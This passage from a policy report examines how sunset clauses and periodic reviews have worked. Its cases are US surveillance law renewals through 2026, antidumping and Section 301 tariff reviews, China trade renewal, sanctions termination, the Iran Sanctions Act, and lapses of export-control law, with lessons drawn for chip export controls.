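| PATRIOT Act, 2006 | Many hearings, little independent evaluation | 14 provisions became permanent; two kept expiry dates, and Congress ordered audits | How agencies used the powers in most cases |
| PATRIOT Act, 2010 and 2011 | Inspector general's audits | Three dated provisions continued unchanged until June 2015 | Mass collection of telephone records |
| PATRIOT Act, 2015 | Reports by two expert panels and a court ruling | Mass collection ended; the provisions continued until December 2019 | Less than before, because of a leak |
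| PATRIOT Act, 2020 | Poor results from a replacement telephone program | The provisions lapsed | Details of those results |
| Section 702, 2012 | Mostly classified briefings | Renewal to 2017 without changes | How many Americans' messages agencies collected |
| Section 702, 2018 | A 2014 report by an independent board | Renewal to 2023 with new rules for searches | The same number |
| Section 702, 2024 | A new report by the board and records of improper searches | Renewal to April 2026 with 56 changes | Which companies a wider definition was meant to reach |
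| Section 702, 2026 | Search counts and an inspector general's report | Two short extensions, then a lapse | A court ruling on uncounted searches |

**Telephone records under the PATRIOT Act.** Section 215, which let the FBI obtain business records, was the most important of three provisions with expiry dates. Another of the three came from a 2004 law and covered suspects with no known link to a foreign group. In May 2006, two months after Congress renewed Section 215, the secret court that oversees intelligence surveillance allowed the National Security Agency to use it to collect records of Americans' telephone calls on a vast scale.

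When Congress voted again in 2010 and 2011, the public and some of the members voting did not know about this program. The Justice Department wrote a classified description for all members in 2011, but the House Intelligence Committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House. Senator Ron Wyden warned that the government had a secret interpretation of the law, but secrecy rules prevented him from explaining it.

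A real review became possible only after Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, exposed the program in June 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, then studied it with access to classified files. In January 2014 the board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The provisions lapsed briefly in June 2015 before Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended mass collection and let agencies request narrower sets of records from telephone companies.

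The replacement telephone program cost about $100 million and produced little useful intelligence, and the National Security Agency shut it down in early 2019. The administration still asked Congress to make the legal power for it permanent. That power and two other provisions lapsed in March 2020, after the House and Senate passed different bills and President Trump, angry about FBI errors in surveillance of a former campaign adviser, threatened a veto. The strong evidence against the telephone program was only part of the reason for the lapse.

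Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from US companies without a court order for each target. Agencies can search these messages for any to or from Americans, and the main dispute at each renewal has been whether they should need a warrant to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) notes that Congress has generally changed the law only when renewing it. The expiry dates therefore affected what the law said, even while it stayed in force.

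In 2024, Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve most FBI searches for information about Americans in advance, and set stricter approval rules for searches about politicians and journalists. It also widened the law to allow collection about the international drug trade and to require many more companies to cooperate.

Two years later, Congress could not tell how well the new safeguards had worked. According to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026), the official number of searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The first large drop came after the FBI changed its own procedures but before the new law. An inspector general found that FBI staff could use a filter to read Americans' messages without the system recording a search.

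Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told CyberScoop that most of these uncounted searches would probably have complied with the rules, but accepted that no data existed to confirm this. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, who favors a warrant requirement, said critics could not tell what good the law had done either. The surveillance court reportedly ruled in March 2026 that the FBI must count such searches. Two senior senators asked the government to publish the ruling within 15 days, but it was still unpublished when the law lapsed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

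WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) reports the government's figure that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702. The figure is evidence that the program is heavily used, but it does not help Congress judge whether a warrant requirement would cause serious harm, which is the question members disagree on.

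An appointment by President Trump also influenced the final votes. In April 2026 Congress extended Section 702 for ten days and then for another 45. The House also approved a renewal to 2029, by 235 votes to 191, but the Senate declined to take it up on June 5, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told CNN that the parties had been close to agreement on an extension. Grayer, Kim and DeChalus (2026) report in *FISA* that Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. A last temporary extension failed in the House by 198 votes to 218.

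Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but collection did not stop. Under the law, existing court approvals remain in force until they expire, and the surveillance court had approved another year of collection in March. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027. In November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the amount collected, but warned that companies might start to refuse orders.

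In early December 2026 Congress had still not restored the law, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The law's supporters wanted a vote before January, when Democrats would take control of Congress. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) explains that a later renewal would probably carry stronger warrant rules. The transition year prevented a sudden loss of intelligence and also gave each side time to hold out for the Congress it preferred.

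### What separates a review from a routine renewal

In the surveillance cases, an expiry date forced a vote but did not give legislators evidence to inform it. The clearest contrast is between 2011 and 2015, when Congress each time faced a deadline for the same legal power. By 2015, members could read a public report from investigators who had seen the classified files and had no stake in the program. Without the leak, the report might never have appeared. A law can provide for such a report by naming an outside evaluator, giving it access to secret material and requiring a public version several months before the deadline.

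The evaluator also needs measures that the agency under review cannot redefine. The FBI's search count looked like a good test of the 2024 changes until the filter became known. A review of BIS's chip controls could face the same difficulty. US law generally keeps individual license applications confidential, and much of the evidence about Chinese military use of AI is classified, so members of Congress may have to rely on the bureau's own totals of its decisions.

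Legislators must be able to change one part of a policy without losing the rest. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 gave ministers emergency powers for two years and required the House of Commons to vote on them every six months. At the first vote, members had 90 minutes to debate and could only keep or reject the temporary powers as a whole. They voted 330 to 24 to keep them. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that advises parliaments, found in *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (2022) that sunset clauses in emergency laws often achieve less than promised. It recommended pairing them with a planned evaluation of how the law has worked.

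Attaching a renewal to a larger bill creates a similar problem. In December 2023, Congress extended Section 702 by four months as part of the annual defense bill, and some senators proposed using the annual defense bill again in late 2026. More than 25 civil society groups objected that members would have no separate vote on a warrant requirement.

Lawmakers can also make a law's renewal depend on evidence. Underhill and Ayres describe two versions of this conditional sunset. In the first, a favorable evaluation lets the legislature vote on renewal, so the law still ends if legislators do nothing. In the second, a favorable evaluation keeps the law in force automatically. This protects a useful control from a dispute like the one over Pulte, but it gives great power to whoever writes the evaluation.

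### Why laws with sunsets are hard to compare with others

Legislators put expiry dates on laws that are controversial, urgent or meant for a temporary purpose, and such laws might not have lasted long anyway. A simple comparison of temporary and permanent laws can therefore greatly overstate the effect of sunset clauses.

Comparing how often laws end with and without sunsets can overstate the effect of sunsets if legislatures put them mostly on laws that would have ended anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that a legislature passes 100 stopgap laws and 100 lasting ones, and puts sunsets on 80 of the stopgaps and 20 of the lasting laws. Suppose also that 90% of stopgaps and 10% of lasting laws end within five years, with or without a sunset. Then 74 of the 100 laws with sunsets will end in that time, compared with 26 of the 100 without. A researcher who counted only endings would wrongly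 conclude that sunsets nearly triple the rate.

The bias can also make sunsets look less effective than they are. Counterterrorism laws often get sunsets because they are contentious, but powerful agencies support them and few legislators want to be blamed if an attack follows a lapse. A study of those laws alone might conclude that sunsets do nothing. Chip controls resemble them in this respect, so Israel's high expiry rate is probably a poor guide to how often Congress would let one expire.

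Comparing provisions of the same law removes some of these differences. After 2006, Congress had to revisit the PATRIOT Act provisions with expiry dates in 2010, 2011, 2015 and 2020, while the 14 permanent provisions needed no further vote. But Congress had kept expiry dates on powers that especially worried its members, and those powers might have drawn attention even without a deadline.

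## Trade restrictions and sanctions that come up for review

Antidumping duties avoid part of this selection problem because governments had to put a five-year limit on all of them at about the same time. An antidumping duty is an extra tariff on goods that a foreign company exports at an unfairly low price, usually below the price it charges at home. The 1994 agreement that created the World Trade Organization (WTO) requires members to end each duty after five years unless they find grounds to keep it.

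Other trade measures also come up for renewal, but the rules differ on who has to act and what they have to show.

| Measure | Who must act to continue it | How often | On what evidence | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antidumping duty | The national trade authority, usually at the request of domestic producers | Every five years | A prediction of dumping and injury without the duty | The duty ends |
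| US tariffs under Section 301 | Any representative of a US industry that benefits | Every four years | None for the request; a wider review follows | The tariffs end |
| Normal US tariff rates for Chinese goods, before 2002 | The president | Every year | A finding required by the Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974 | Much higher tariffs return |
| Iran Sanctions Act | Congress | Every five or ten years | None required | The law expires |

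### Five-year reviews of antidumping duties

An anti-dumping duty can continue past its fifth year only if ending it would probably lead to further dumping and further harm to the domestic industry. The authority has to predict what would happen without the duty, but it does not have to show that the exporter is dumping now. A reviewer of chip controls would similarly have to predict what China would buy and build without them.

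Howse and Staiger explain in *United States – Sunset Review* that the US Commerce Department predicts whether dumping would continue or return, and the International Trade Commission predicts whether US producers would suffer material injury. Commerce opens each review automatically but ends the duty if no US producer responds.

Commerce's 1998 policy on these reviews made its half of the test easy to meet, even though the burden formally falls on the government that wants to keep the duty. Commerce would normally predict more dumping if the exporter had kept dumping despite the duty, had stopped selling in the United States, or had stopped dumping but sold much less. The exporter's best hope was to raise its prices and still maintain its sales, which few companies can do while paying an extra tariff.

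Almost any result therefore counted as a reason to continue. In a 2002 article on the early reviews, the economist Michael Moore found that Commerce hardly ever ruled against a domestic producer that took part. Officials reviewing chip controls could likewise justify renewal whatever the result, by taking a fall in Chinese purchases as proof that the controls work and a rise as proof that China still needs restraining.

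The injury test gave exporters a better chance, and many producers did not bother to defend old duties. Roughly half of the US duties that dated from before 1995 ended in the first round of reviews. Requiring beneficiaries to come forward seems to work well for removing restrictions that nobody values any longer, but it does much less to remove those that help a few companies and cost everyone else more than the companies gain.

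The best international evidence comes from *Anti-Dumping Sunset Reviews* (de Melo, Cadot and Tumurchudur, 2007), which counts how many antidumping measures ended worldwide each year from 1979 to 2005. Before the WTO agreement, 100 additional duties in one year led to between zero and two additional removals five years later, compared with about 45 after the agreement. Duties covered by the agreement also ended sooner on average.

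De Melo and colleagues compared measures that the agreement covered with measures it did not, and found signs that this change was at least partly voluntary. Much of it came from countries that had used antidumping duties little or only recently, while the large, traditional users changed less. That is discouraging for US chip controls, because the United States is one of the traditional users and has well-organized industries and experienced trade lawyers.

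The 45% figure also covers removals at only one point in a duty's life. If every review ended 45% of the surviving duties, 55% would remain after the first review, 30% after the second and 17% after the third. The actual shares after later reviews could well be higher, because the duties that remain tend to have the most determined defenders.

A five-year duty can also last longer than five years, because it may stay in force while the authority reviews it. *How Long are Five Years?* examines all 21 jurisdictions that have imposed more than 50 antidumping duties and finds that most count the next five years from the end of the review. If each review takes a year, the second is due in year 11 and the third in year 17, rather than in years 10 and 15 as under a strict five-year cycle.

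Exporting countries have had limited success in using WTO disputes to tighten the test. In a case about steel pipe from Mexico, which Bown and Wauters discuss in *United States – Anti-Dumping Measures*, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the authority did not have to show a causal link between the likely dumping and the likely injury. In an earlier case about pipe from Argentina, the same body made it hard to challenge a national law that allows violations without requiring them. *United States-sunset reviews of anti-dumping measures on oil country tubular goods* criticizes that ruling for reducing governments' incentive to challenge such laws. If a law goes unchallenged, an exporter may have to contest one review after another.

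### The four-year review of US tariffs on China

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative impose tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. The first Trump administration began using it against China in July 2018, after an investigation into how China obtained US technology. The tariffs eventually covered well over half of US imports from China.

The law ends such tariffs after four years unless someone who benefits from them asks in writing, during the last 60 days, to keep them. One request is enough, and it does not have to include evidence that the tariffs are working. Importers and consumers who pay more because of the tariffs have no matching right to end them.

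In 2022 the Trade Representative notified the industries concerned and received hundreds of requests to continue the tariffs. The tariffs therefore stayed in place, and the office began the review that the law requires after such a request. In this review, the office must consider whether the tariffs have achieved their purpose, whether other measures would work better, and how the tariffs have affected the US economy, including consumers.

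The office published its findings in May 2024, after receiving nearly 1,500 public comments. It concluded that the tariffs had encouraged China to take some steps against the practices, but many of the practices continued and some had grown worse. It also reported that most economic studies found a small overall loss to the United States and higher production in the industries the tariffs protected most directly.

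The government kept the existing tariffs and raised some of them. Its final decision in September 2024 increased the rate on Chinese electric vehicles from 25% to 100%, and the rate on semiconductors from 25% to 50%, effective at the start of 2025 for semiconductors. The increases applied to about $18 billion of annual imports, a small part of the total.

This review had a broad scope and a published record, which many of the surveillance renewals lacked. But its findings did not clearly support either keeping or ending the tariffs. The administration read China's persistence as a reason for more pressure, though an official could also have read it as evidence that tariffs do not change China's conduct. The law required the review to assess whether the tariffs had been effective but did not define how much progress would count.

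Repeated reviews also take time and money. In this case, two years passed between the requests and the final decision, and importers paid the tariffs throughout. In a full antidumping review, the International Trade Commission normally has up to 360 days to send questionnaires to producers, importers and foreign suppliers, hold a hearing and reach a decision. Companies on both sides pay lawyers and economists to take part, and the process can start again a few years later, so a small exporter may find it cheaper to leave the market.

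### What yearly renewal cost trade with China

Uncertainty about whether a policy will continue can alone lose companies money. Economists have measured this effect in US trade with China before 2002, when the low US tariff on Chinese goods was temporary.

From 1980, Chinese goods entered the United States at normal tariff rates, but the president had to renew that treatment every year and Congress could vote to block it. The House passed resolutions against renewal in 1990, 1991 and 1992, although none took effect. If renewal had failed, Chinese goods would have faced rates that mostly dated from the Smoot–Hawley Tariff Act of 1930. Congress agreed in 2000 to make the normal rates permanent once China joined the WTO, and the change took effect at the start of 2002. The tariffs that importers paid hardly changed, so economists could study the effect of removing the threat of higher tariffs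 separately from the effect of a tariff cut.

In *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (2016), Justin Pierce and Peter Schott subtracted each industry's normal tariff from the rate that would have applied if renewal had failed. In 1999 the average normal rate was about 4% and the average threatened rate about 37%, a gap of 33 percentage points. Most of the variation in this gap between industries came from the threatened rates. Because Congress had set those rates decades earlier, the gap was unlikely to reflect which industries were already in trouble in the 1990s.

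Pierce and Schott then compared employment in industries with large and small gaps, before and after the change. Being three-quarters of the way up the ranking of gaps, rather than a quarter, was associated with an additional employment loss of about 8%. Imports from China also grew faster where the gap had been larger. They found no similar pattern in the European Union, which had not threatened China with a comparable increase.

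Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão focused on the decisions of Chinese exporters in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare* (2017). A company that wants to sell in a new country has to spend money to find customers, adapt its products and meet local rules, and it cannot recover that money if it leaves. The risk of a higher tariff therefore gives it a reason to wait. The same logic gives delay a quasi-option value for governments.

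Their measure was the share of an exporter's profit that would disappear if renewal failed. In their main calculations, this share is 1 − (*L* ÷ *H*)³, where *L* is 1 plus the normal tariff and *H* is 1 plus the threatened one. With Pierce and Schott's average rates, the loss is 1 − (1.04 ÷ 1.37)³, or about 56%.

Even a small chance of such a loss can keep a company out. Suppose that entering the US market costs 115 and brings a profit of 25 a year for five years. The company would earn 125 in total, so it should enter. But if there is a 10% chance after each year that renewal fails for good, cutting its profit to 11 a year, its expected total profit falls to about 112. It then stays out, and trade is lower even if Congress renews the low tariff every time.

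Handley and Limão estimated that removing the threat explained more than a third of the growth in Chinese exports to the United States between 2000 and 2005, and that lower prices raised US consumers' incomes by as much as a permanent tariff cut of 13 percentage points would have. Yearly renewal had acted like a substantial extra tariff that raised no revenue.

US consumers paid higher prices while the threat lasted, but on Pierce and Schott's evidence it also protected some factory jobs. A government could therefore use a renewal date with an uncertain outcome as a trade barrier, though it would have trouble controlling the size of the barrier.

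Both studies face the objection that much else changed when China joined the WTO. China cut its import tariffs, gave more companies the right to export and opened further to foreign investment, while rich countries began to remove quotas on clothing. Pierce and Schott adjusted for several of these changes and still found an effect. In *How Did China's WTO Entry Affect U.S. Prices?*, Mary Amiti and colleagues attributed much of the fall in US prices to China's lower tariffs on the materials its factories imported. Handley and Limão's estimate of consumers' gains also depends on their economic model, including their assumptions about how exporters judged the risk.

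The measure has a deeper problem, because the industries with the largest gaps also received the largest actual tariff cuts when the United States first gave China normal rates in 1980. George Alessandria and colleagues argue in *Trade-Policy Dynamics* that exporters took many years to respond to those cuts, and that much of the risk of losing the low rates had faded before 2001. If they are right, some of the later growth in trade was a slow response to the old tariff cuts. This weakens the estimates of how much the 2002 change achieved, but the threat may still have done harm, since exporters may have held back most in the years when the risk seemed greatest.

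In separate work on the 1990s, Alessandria and colleagues found that US importers bought more from China shortly before each annual renewal decision and less afterward. Chip buyers could similarly stock up before their permission to buy expires.

For chip policy, it matters whether the expiry date applies to the permission to export or to the restriction. If the permission lapses each year unless officials renew it, US sellers and their customers will invest less in the trade, even if officials always renew it. If the restriction lapses unless renewed, companies building substitutes in China face the same uncertainty, because Nvidia might return to the market just as their factories open.

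### How sanctions end

Sanctions resemble chip controls more closely than tariffs do, since sanctions and chip controls both put pressure on a foreign state for security reasons. *International Sanctions Termination Dataset* (Attia and Grauvogel, 2021) covers 399 cases from 1990 to 2018, including some that began earlier, of sanctions by the United States, the European Union, the United Nations and regional organizations. It includes any expiry date, review provisions and conditions for ending that each measure has.

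Most sanctions end. *Easier In Than Out* (Attia and Grauvogel, 2019) reports that about 85% of the 292 cases in an earlier version of the data had ended by 2018. Fewer than half ended with even partial compliance by the target, so governments often gave up on sanctions that had not worked. They removed the measures gradually in more than 43% of cases.

Sanctions can seem to last longer than most of them do because the long-lasting ones accumulate. If 85 of every 100 sanctions lasted four years and the other 15 lasted 40 years, and new sanctions started at a steady rate, the 40-year ones would make up about 64% of those in force at any moment. Someone who looked only at current sanctions would conclude that most sanctions last for decades, even though 85% of them end after four years.

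Estimates of how often sanctions end can also depend on how a case is defined and which years are covered. The Loop's *Why terminating sanctions is more difficult than initiating them* uses a different database, with 1,325 cases from 1950 to 2022, and calls termination statistically rare. A large wave of measures against Russia began in 2022 and had no time to end before the data stopped.

US sanctions lasted longest in Attia and Grauvogel's early data, at eight years on average, compared with seven for the UN, six for the EU and five for regional organizations. US sanctions were also the least likely to include terms for ending them. Only 5% had expiry dates, about 10% had review provisions, and more than a third of the documents that imposed them stated no clear objective. Most UN sanctions included both a review provision and conditions for relief.

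The comparison suggests that design matters, but UN sanctions differ from US ones in other ways. Most UN sanctions respond to armed conflicts, which may end, and the Security Council has to agree on them. UN sanctions also lasted only a year less on average, despite their better design. Portela (2025), in *Termination of sanctions*, credits the UN's sunset clauses with making sanctions easier to end. She adds that governments often leave some measures in place after the crisis has passed or they have achieved their main aims.

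In a thesis on all 245 US cases in the dataset, Hedman found that clear conditions for ending sanctions made them more likely to succeed. Expiry dates had no statistically significant effect, and review provisions may have slightly reduced the chance of success. The result for expiry dates is some evidence against the worry that a target will simply wait for a dated sanction to expire, because a strong effect of that kind should have lowered the success rate.

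The test was weak, however. If 5% of the 245 cases had expiry dates, that is only about a dozen, and the test could easily miss a real effect. Many US cases were also not independent. In 2003 the United States sanctioned more than 35 countries for refusing to protect Americans from the International Criminal Court, and in 2009 President Obama lifted sanctions of this type against 44 countries. Dozens of cases therefore reflect one change of policy under a new president. Success in the thesis also means that the target changed its conduct, so the results do not show whether an expiry date helps a government drop a sanction that has failed.

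Attia and Grauvogel cite the EU's arms embargo on China as an example of what can happen when sanctions have no review or sunset clause. The EU imposed the embargo after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. It is still formally in place, although it has almost no effect on EU arms sales to China. A review might have led governments to enforce it properly or end it.

### The Iran Sanctions Act

The Iran Sanctions Act of 1996 is one of the few US sanctions laws with an expiry date, and Congress has never let it lapse. The act requires the president to penalize foreign companies that invest in Iran's petroleum industry. Congress first set it to expire after five years, then renewed it for about five years at a time until 2016, when it extended the act for ten years.

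The 2016 renewal passed the Senate 99 to 0 and the House 419 to 1, according to Davis Polk's *Senate Votes Unanimously to Extend Iran Sanctions Act* (2016). US Congress' *Iran Sanctions Extension Act* (2016) changed only the expiry date, from December 31, 2016 to December 31, 2026. Yet the case for the sanctions had changed since the previous renewal. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear work and the United States had suspended the act's main penalties. The Obama administration considered the renewal unnecessary because it could restore sanctions by other means. Obama let the bill become law without signing it, according to Steptoe's *Iran Sanctions Extension Act Becomes Law Without President Obama's Signature*.

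In May 2025 the House passed the *Solidify Iran Sanctions Act of 2025*, which would have made the Iran Sanctions Act permanent by removing its expiry date. A supporter argued in the Congressional Record (2025) that Iran must learn it "cannot wait out our sanctions." But after almost 30 years of renewals, Iran had little reason to expect the act to lapse.

The act was due to expire on December 31, 2026, and Congress had several developments to consider before then. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, and a ceasefire followed in April. In June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum under which a final deal would end all US sanctions. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in August that the 60 days allowed for that deal had passed, that fighting had resumed and that President Trump had described the memorandum as over.

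Congress added the renewal to a bill about Russia. In July, Trump urged Republicans to include Iran as a tribute to the bill's late author, Senator Lindsey Graham. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, expected little resistance "because we would do it anyway", as Gungor (2026) reports in *US Senate majority leader says Iran sanctions added to Russia bill*. Jewish Insider's *Senate rolls Iran sanctions extension into Russia sanctions bill* (2026) called the five-year extension a relatively minor change to the package. The administration supported the extension in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026), arguing that the president needed the act's powers to stop Iran from promoting terrorism or acquiring nuclear weapons.

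The combined bill passed the Senate by 86 votes to 11 and the House by 262 to 159, according to Khaama Press' *Trump Signs Russia Sanctions Package, Extending US Iran Sanctions Through 2031* (2026). Trump signed it on September 18, according to The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 5334 Signed into Law* (2026), and the act now runs until the end of 2031. The closer vote is weak evidence of how much support the Iran sanctions had, because members were also voting on new sanctions against Russia and possible tariffs on countries that buy Russian energy.

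*How Long Is Too Long?*, a blog post from the American Review of International Arbitration, distinguishes sanctions that officials genuinely reassess from those they renew as "a purely formal exercise." The 2016 renewal and Thune's remark both fit the second description. Renewal could still have been the right decision in 2026, when the two countries were fighting again, but Congress did not need the act's record over the previous decade to make that decision.

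The power to waive penalties did more to adapt US policy than the expiry date did. It let the Obama administration suspend the act's penalties in 2016 without a vote in Congress, and let the first Trump administration restore them in 2018. The same flexibility meant that Iran could not count on relief lasting beyond the next US election.

Letting the act expire would have ended only some of the US sanctions on Iran. Global Sanctions' *US Congress research service updates Iran sanctions report* (2026) lists newer laws that penalize ports and refineries for handling Iranian oil and restrict exports of certain foreign-made technology to Iran. Those laws and several executive orders would have stayed in force. The United States has designated more than 1,100 entities under its Iran sanctions, and many of these designations do not depend on the 1996 act.

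## Export controls continued by emergency after their law lapsed

Congress has never let the Iran Sanctions Act expire, but it let the main US law on export controls expire six times between 1983 and 2001. Each time, the president kept the controls in place by declaring a national emergency, giving the law's expiry as one of the reasons, and ordering the Commerce Department to keep applying its rules.

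The lapsed law was the Export Administration Act of 1979, most of which ECRA later replaced. The 1979 act let the department require licenses for exports of civilian goods with military uses and restrict US companies' cooperation with foreign boycotts of friendly countries. The emergency power came from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). IEEPA lets a president restrict foreign transactions, including exports, after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad.

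### Six lapses in 18 years

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists the six emergency orders. Harris and Bialos's *The Strange New World of United States Export Controls* (1985) describes the first two lapses, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* covers the later ones.

| Act expired | Emergency order | Congress's next step | Time without the Act |
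|---|---|---|---|
| October 14, 1983 | 12444 | Revived the Act in December 1983 | Seven weeks |
| March 30, 1984 | 12470 | Renewed and amended it in July 1985 | 15 months |
| September 30, 1990 | 12730 | Passed a temporary extension in 1993 | More than two years |
| June 30, 1994 | 12923 | Passed another temporary extension in 1994 | Less than two months |
| August 20, 1994 | 12924 | Extended the Act in November 2000, for nine months | More than six years |
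| August 20, 2001 | 13222 | Replaced most of it with ECRA in August 2018 | Almost 17 years |

In total, the Act was out of force for about 27 of the 35 years between the first lapse and ECRA.

Both houses wanted export controls to continue, but the second lapse lasted 15 months because they disagreed over particular terms. In seven months of work in 1984, House and Senate negotiators settled nearly everything except whether the Defense Department should review some exports to non-communist countries and whether to restrict bank loans to South Africa. The Senate offered to give up the Defense Department's review if the House gave up the loan restrictions, but the House refused. Congress still approved money to run the controls in the following fiscal year.

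President George W. Bush signed the last of the six orders, Executive Order 13222, three days before the Act expired. He declared the emergency "in light of the expiration of the Export Administration Act of 1979", as Trump (2025) later told Congress in *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations*. President Reagan had used the same words in 1984. Congress had set the expiry date, so this part of the threat was predictable.

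### Why Congress left itself a fallback

Presidents had kept export rules in force through at least four earlier lapses, between 1972 and 1976, by using the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. While Congress was writing IEEPA in 1977, the Carter administration asked it to make the export law permanent. A House committee refused because "such important regulatory legislation should be periodically reviewed." But the committee's report also noted that a president could use IEEPA to continue the controls if the law lapsed, so missing the deadline would have little effect.

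There was a good argument for a fallback. Homer Moyer, a Commerce Department lawyer, told Congress in 1977 that even a short lapse in controls could do permanent damage, because a foreign buyer might need to acquire a strategic technology only once to produce it without limit.

However, the fallback fit poorly with IEEPA's purpose. The same House report described emergencies as "rare and brief" and distinguished them from "normal, ongoing problems." Harris and Bialos doubted that a lapse met this standard, because foreign access to US technology was the ordinary problem the export law existed to manage. They still expected judges to accept the president's decision, since courts usually treat the existence of a foreign emergency as a political question.

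IEEPA also shifted the benefit of a lapse to the president. Harris and Bialos pointed out that he could veto a renewal bill he disliked and run the controls under emergency powers instead.

The 1979 Act had given the president powers but also limited them. Foreign policy controls ended each year unless the president renewed them. The Commerce Department also had to lift a national security control if foreign suppliers offered enough of a comparable product, unless the president overruled it. The restrictions stayed in place during a lapse, but Harris and Bialos argued that the president could then legally ignore Congress's limits and redesign the whole system.

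Presidents mostly kept the existing rules, but they also made large changes while the export law was lapsed. In 1991, during the third lapse, the government introduced "catch-all" controls. These require a license for any product if the exporter knows the buyer will use it to develop nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. In December 1995, during the fifth lapse, President Clinton issued a new licensing procedure by executive order, and three months later the Commerce Department published its reorganized export regulations.

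Some of these changes helped exporters. Clinton's order gave other agencies 30 days to recommend approval or denial of an application and set a 90-day limit for settling disputes between them. A president can thus improve a policy while its law has lapsed, but a later president can undo the improvement just as easily.

### Yearly renewals and a lost veto

Congress tried to prevent permanent emergencies by passing the National Emergencies Act in 1976, after its committees found that the country had spent over four decades under declared emergencies. The act ends each emergency on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice to continue it. It also requires each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency.

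The yearly deadline is a sunset clause, but whoever holds the emergency powers can renew them without producing new evidence. The six-month review is weaker, because the emergency continues even if Congress never meets to hold it. Congress has seldom carried out these reviews, though the 2001 export control emergency alone should have had more than 30 before ECRA became law. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2025) found in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a Congressional Research Service study, that Congress had not tried to end any IEEPA emergency before 2023.

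A Supreme Court decision also made emergencies harder to end. The original emergencies law let Congress end one by concurrent resolution. In *INS v. Chadha* (June 1983), the Court struck down a law that let a single house overrule the executive branch's decision to let an immigrant stay in the country. The one-house vote had bypassed the constitutional requirement that Congress present legislation to the president for signature or veto. A concurrent resolution does not go to the president either, so Congress later amended the emergencies law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

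Assuming every member votes, ending an emergency took 218 representatives and 51 senators under the old rule. Ending one over a president's veto now takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so 34 senators who side with the president can keep an emergency in force.

Even the original power was hard to use against a particular export rule because, as Harris and Bialos noted, ending the emergency would cancel every regulation that depended on it. Members who disliked one control would have had to give up all of them, at least until Congress passed a new law.

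By September 1, 2025, presidents had declared 77 emergencies under IEEPA, and 46 were still in force, up from 69 and 39 in January 2024. According to Casey and colleagues, these emergencies often last nearly a decade. The oldest dates from the Iran hostage crisis of November 1979. In the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), President Trump extended it beyond its 47th anniversary because relations with Iran "have not yet normalized."

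Missing the yearly renewal deadline does not always change much either. The Brennan Center lists an emergency over Russian uranium that expired in June 2013, but President Obama had declared another a year earlier that protected the same property. The center also found that a second Iran emergency, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, but presidents have kept renewing it since.

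The export control emergency declared in 2001 has outlasted the lapse in the law that caused it. In an earlier notice of the same title, Trump (2018) extended the emergency on August 8, 2018, because Congress "has not renewed" the Export Administration Act. The notice appeared in the Federal Register on August 13, the day he signed ECRA. The new law has no expiry date, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now uses it as the main authority for its rules, including *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

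But ECRA kept three sections of the 1979 Act. They provide for sanctions on foreign companies that violate multilateral export controls or contribute to the spread of missiles or chemical and biological weapons. Congress directed the president to carry out these sections under IEEPA, which requires an emergency. In the 2019 notice, reported by International Trade Compliance Update, the president gave this as the new reason to continue the emergency. Biden (2023) repeated it in a notice of the same title.

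The latest renewal is in the House of Representatives' document of the same title (2026), dated August 13, eight years after Trump signed ECRA. The emergency has lasted more than 25 years and now serves a much narrower purpose than it did originally. Congress could have given the remaining sanctions a permanent legal basis in 2018, but leaving them under the existing emergency was simpler.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations also lagged behind the change. In June 2025, their *Statutory authority* section still listed the 1979 Act as their main legal basis and described it as "not permanent legislation."

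### What the lapses cost

Exporters needed the same licenses during a lapse, but the government had weaker powers to punish violations. In 1984, a company that criminally violated national security controls under the Act faced a fine of up to $1 million or five times the value of its exports, whichever was greater. Under IEEPA, the maximum was $50,000. For an illegal sale worth $2 million, the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $50,000.

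Congress did not fix this until October 2007, when it raised IEEPA's criminal penalties to $1 million and 20 years in prison and its civil penalties to $250,000. The expired Act had allowed civil penalties of only $100,000 for violations of national security controls. Strengthening the emergency law gave members even less reason to renew the expired Act.

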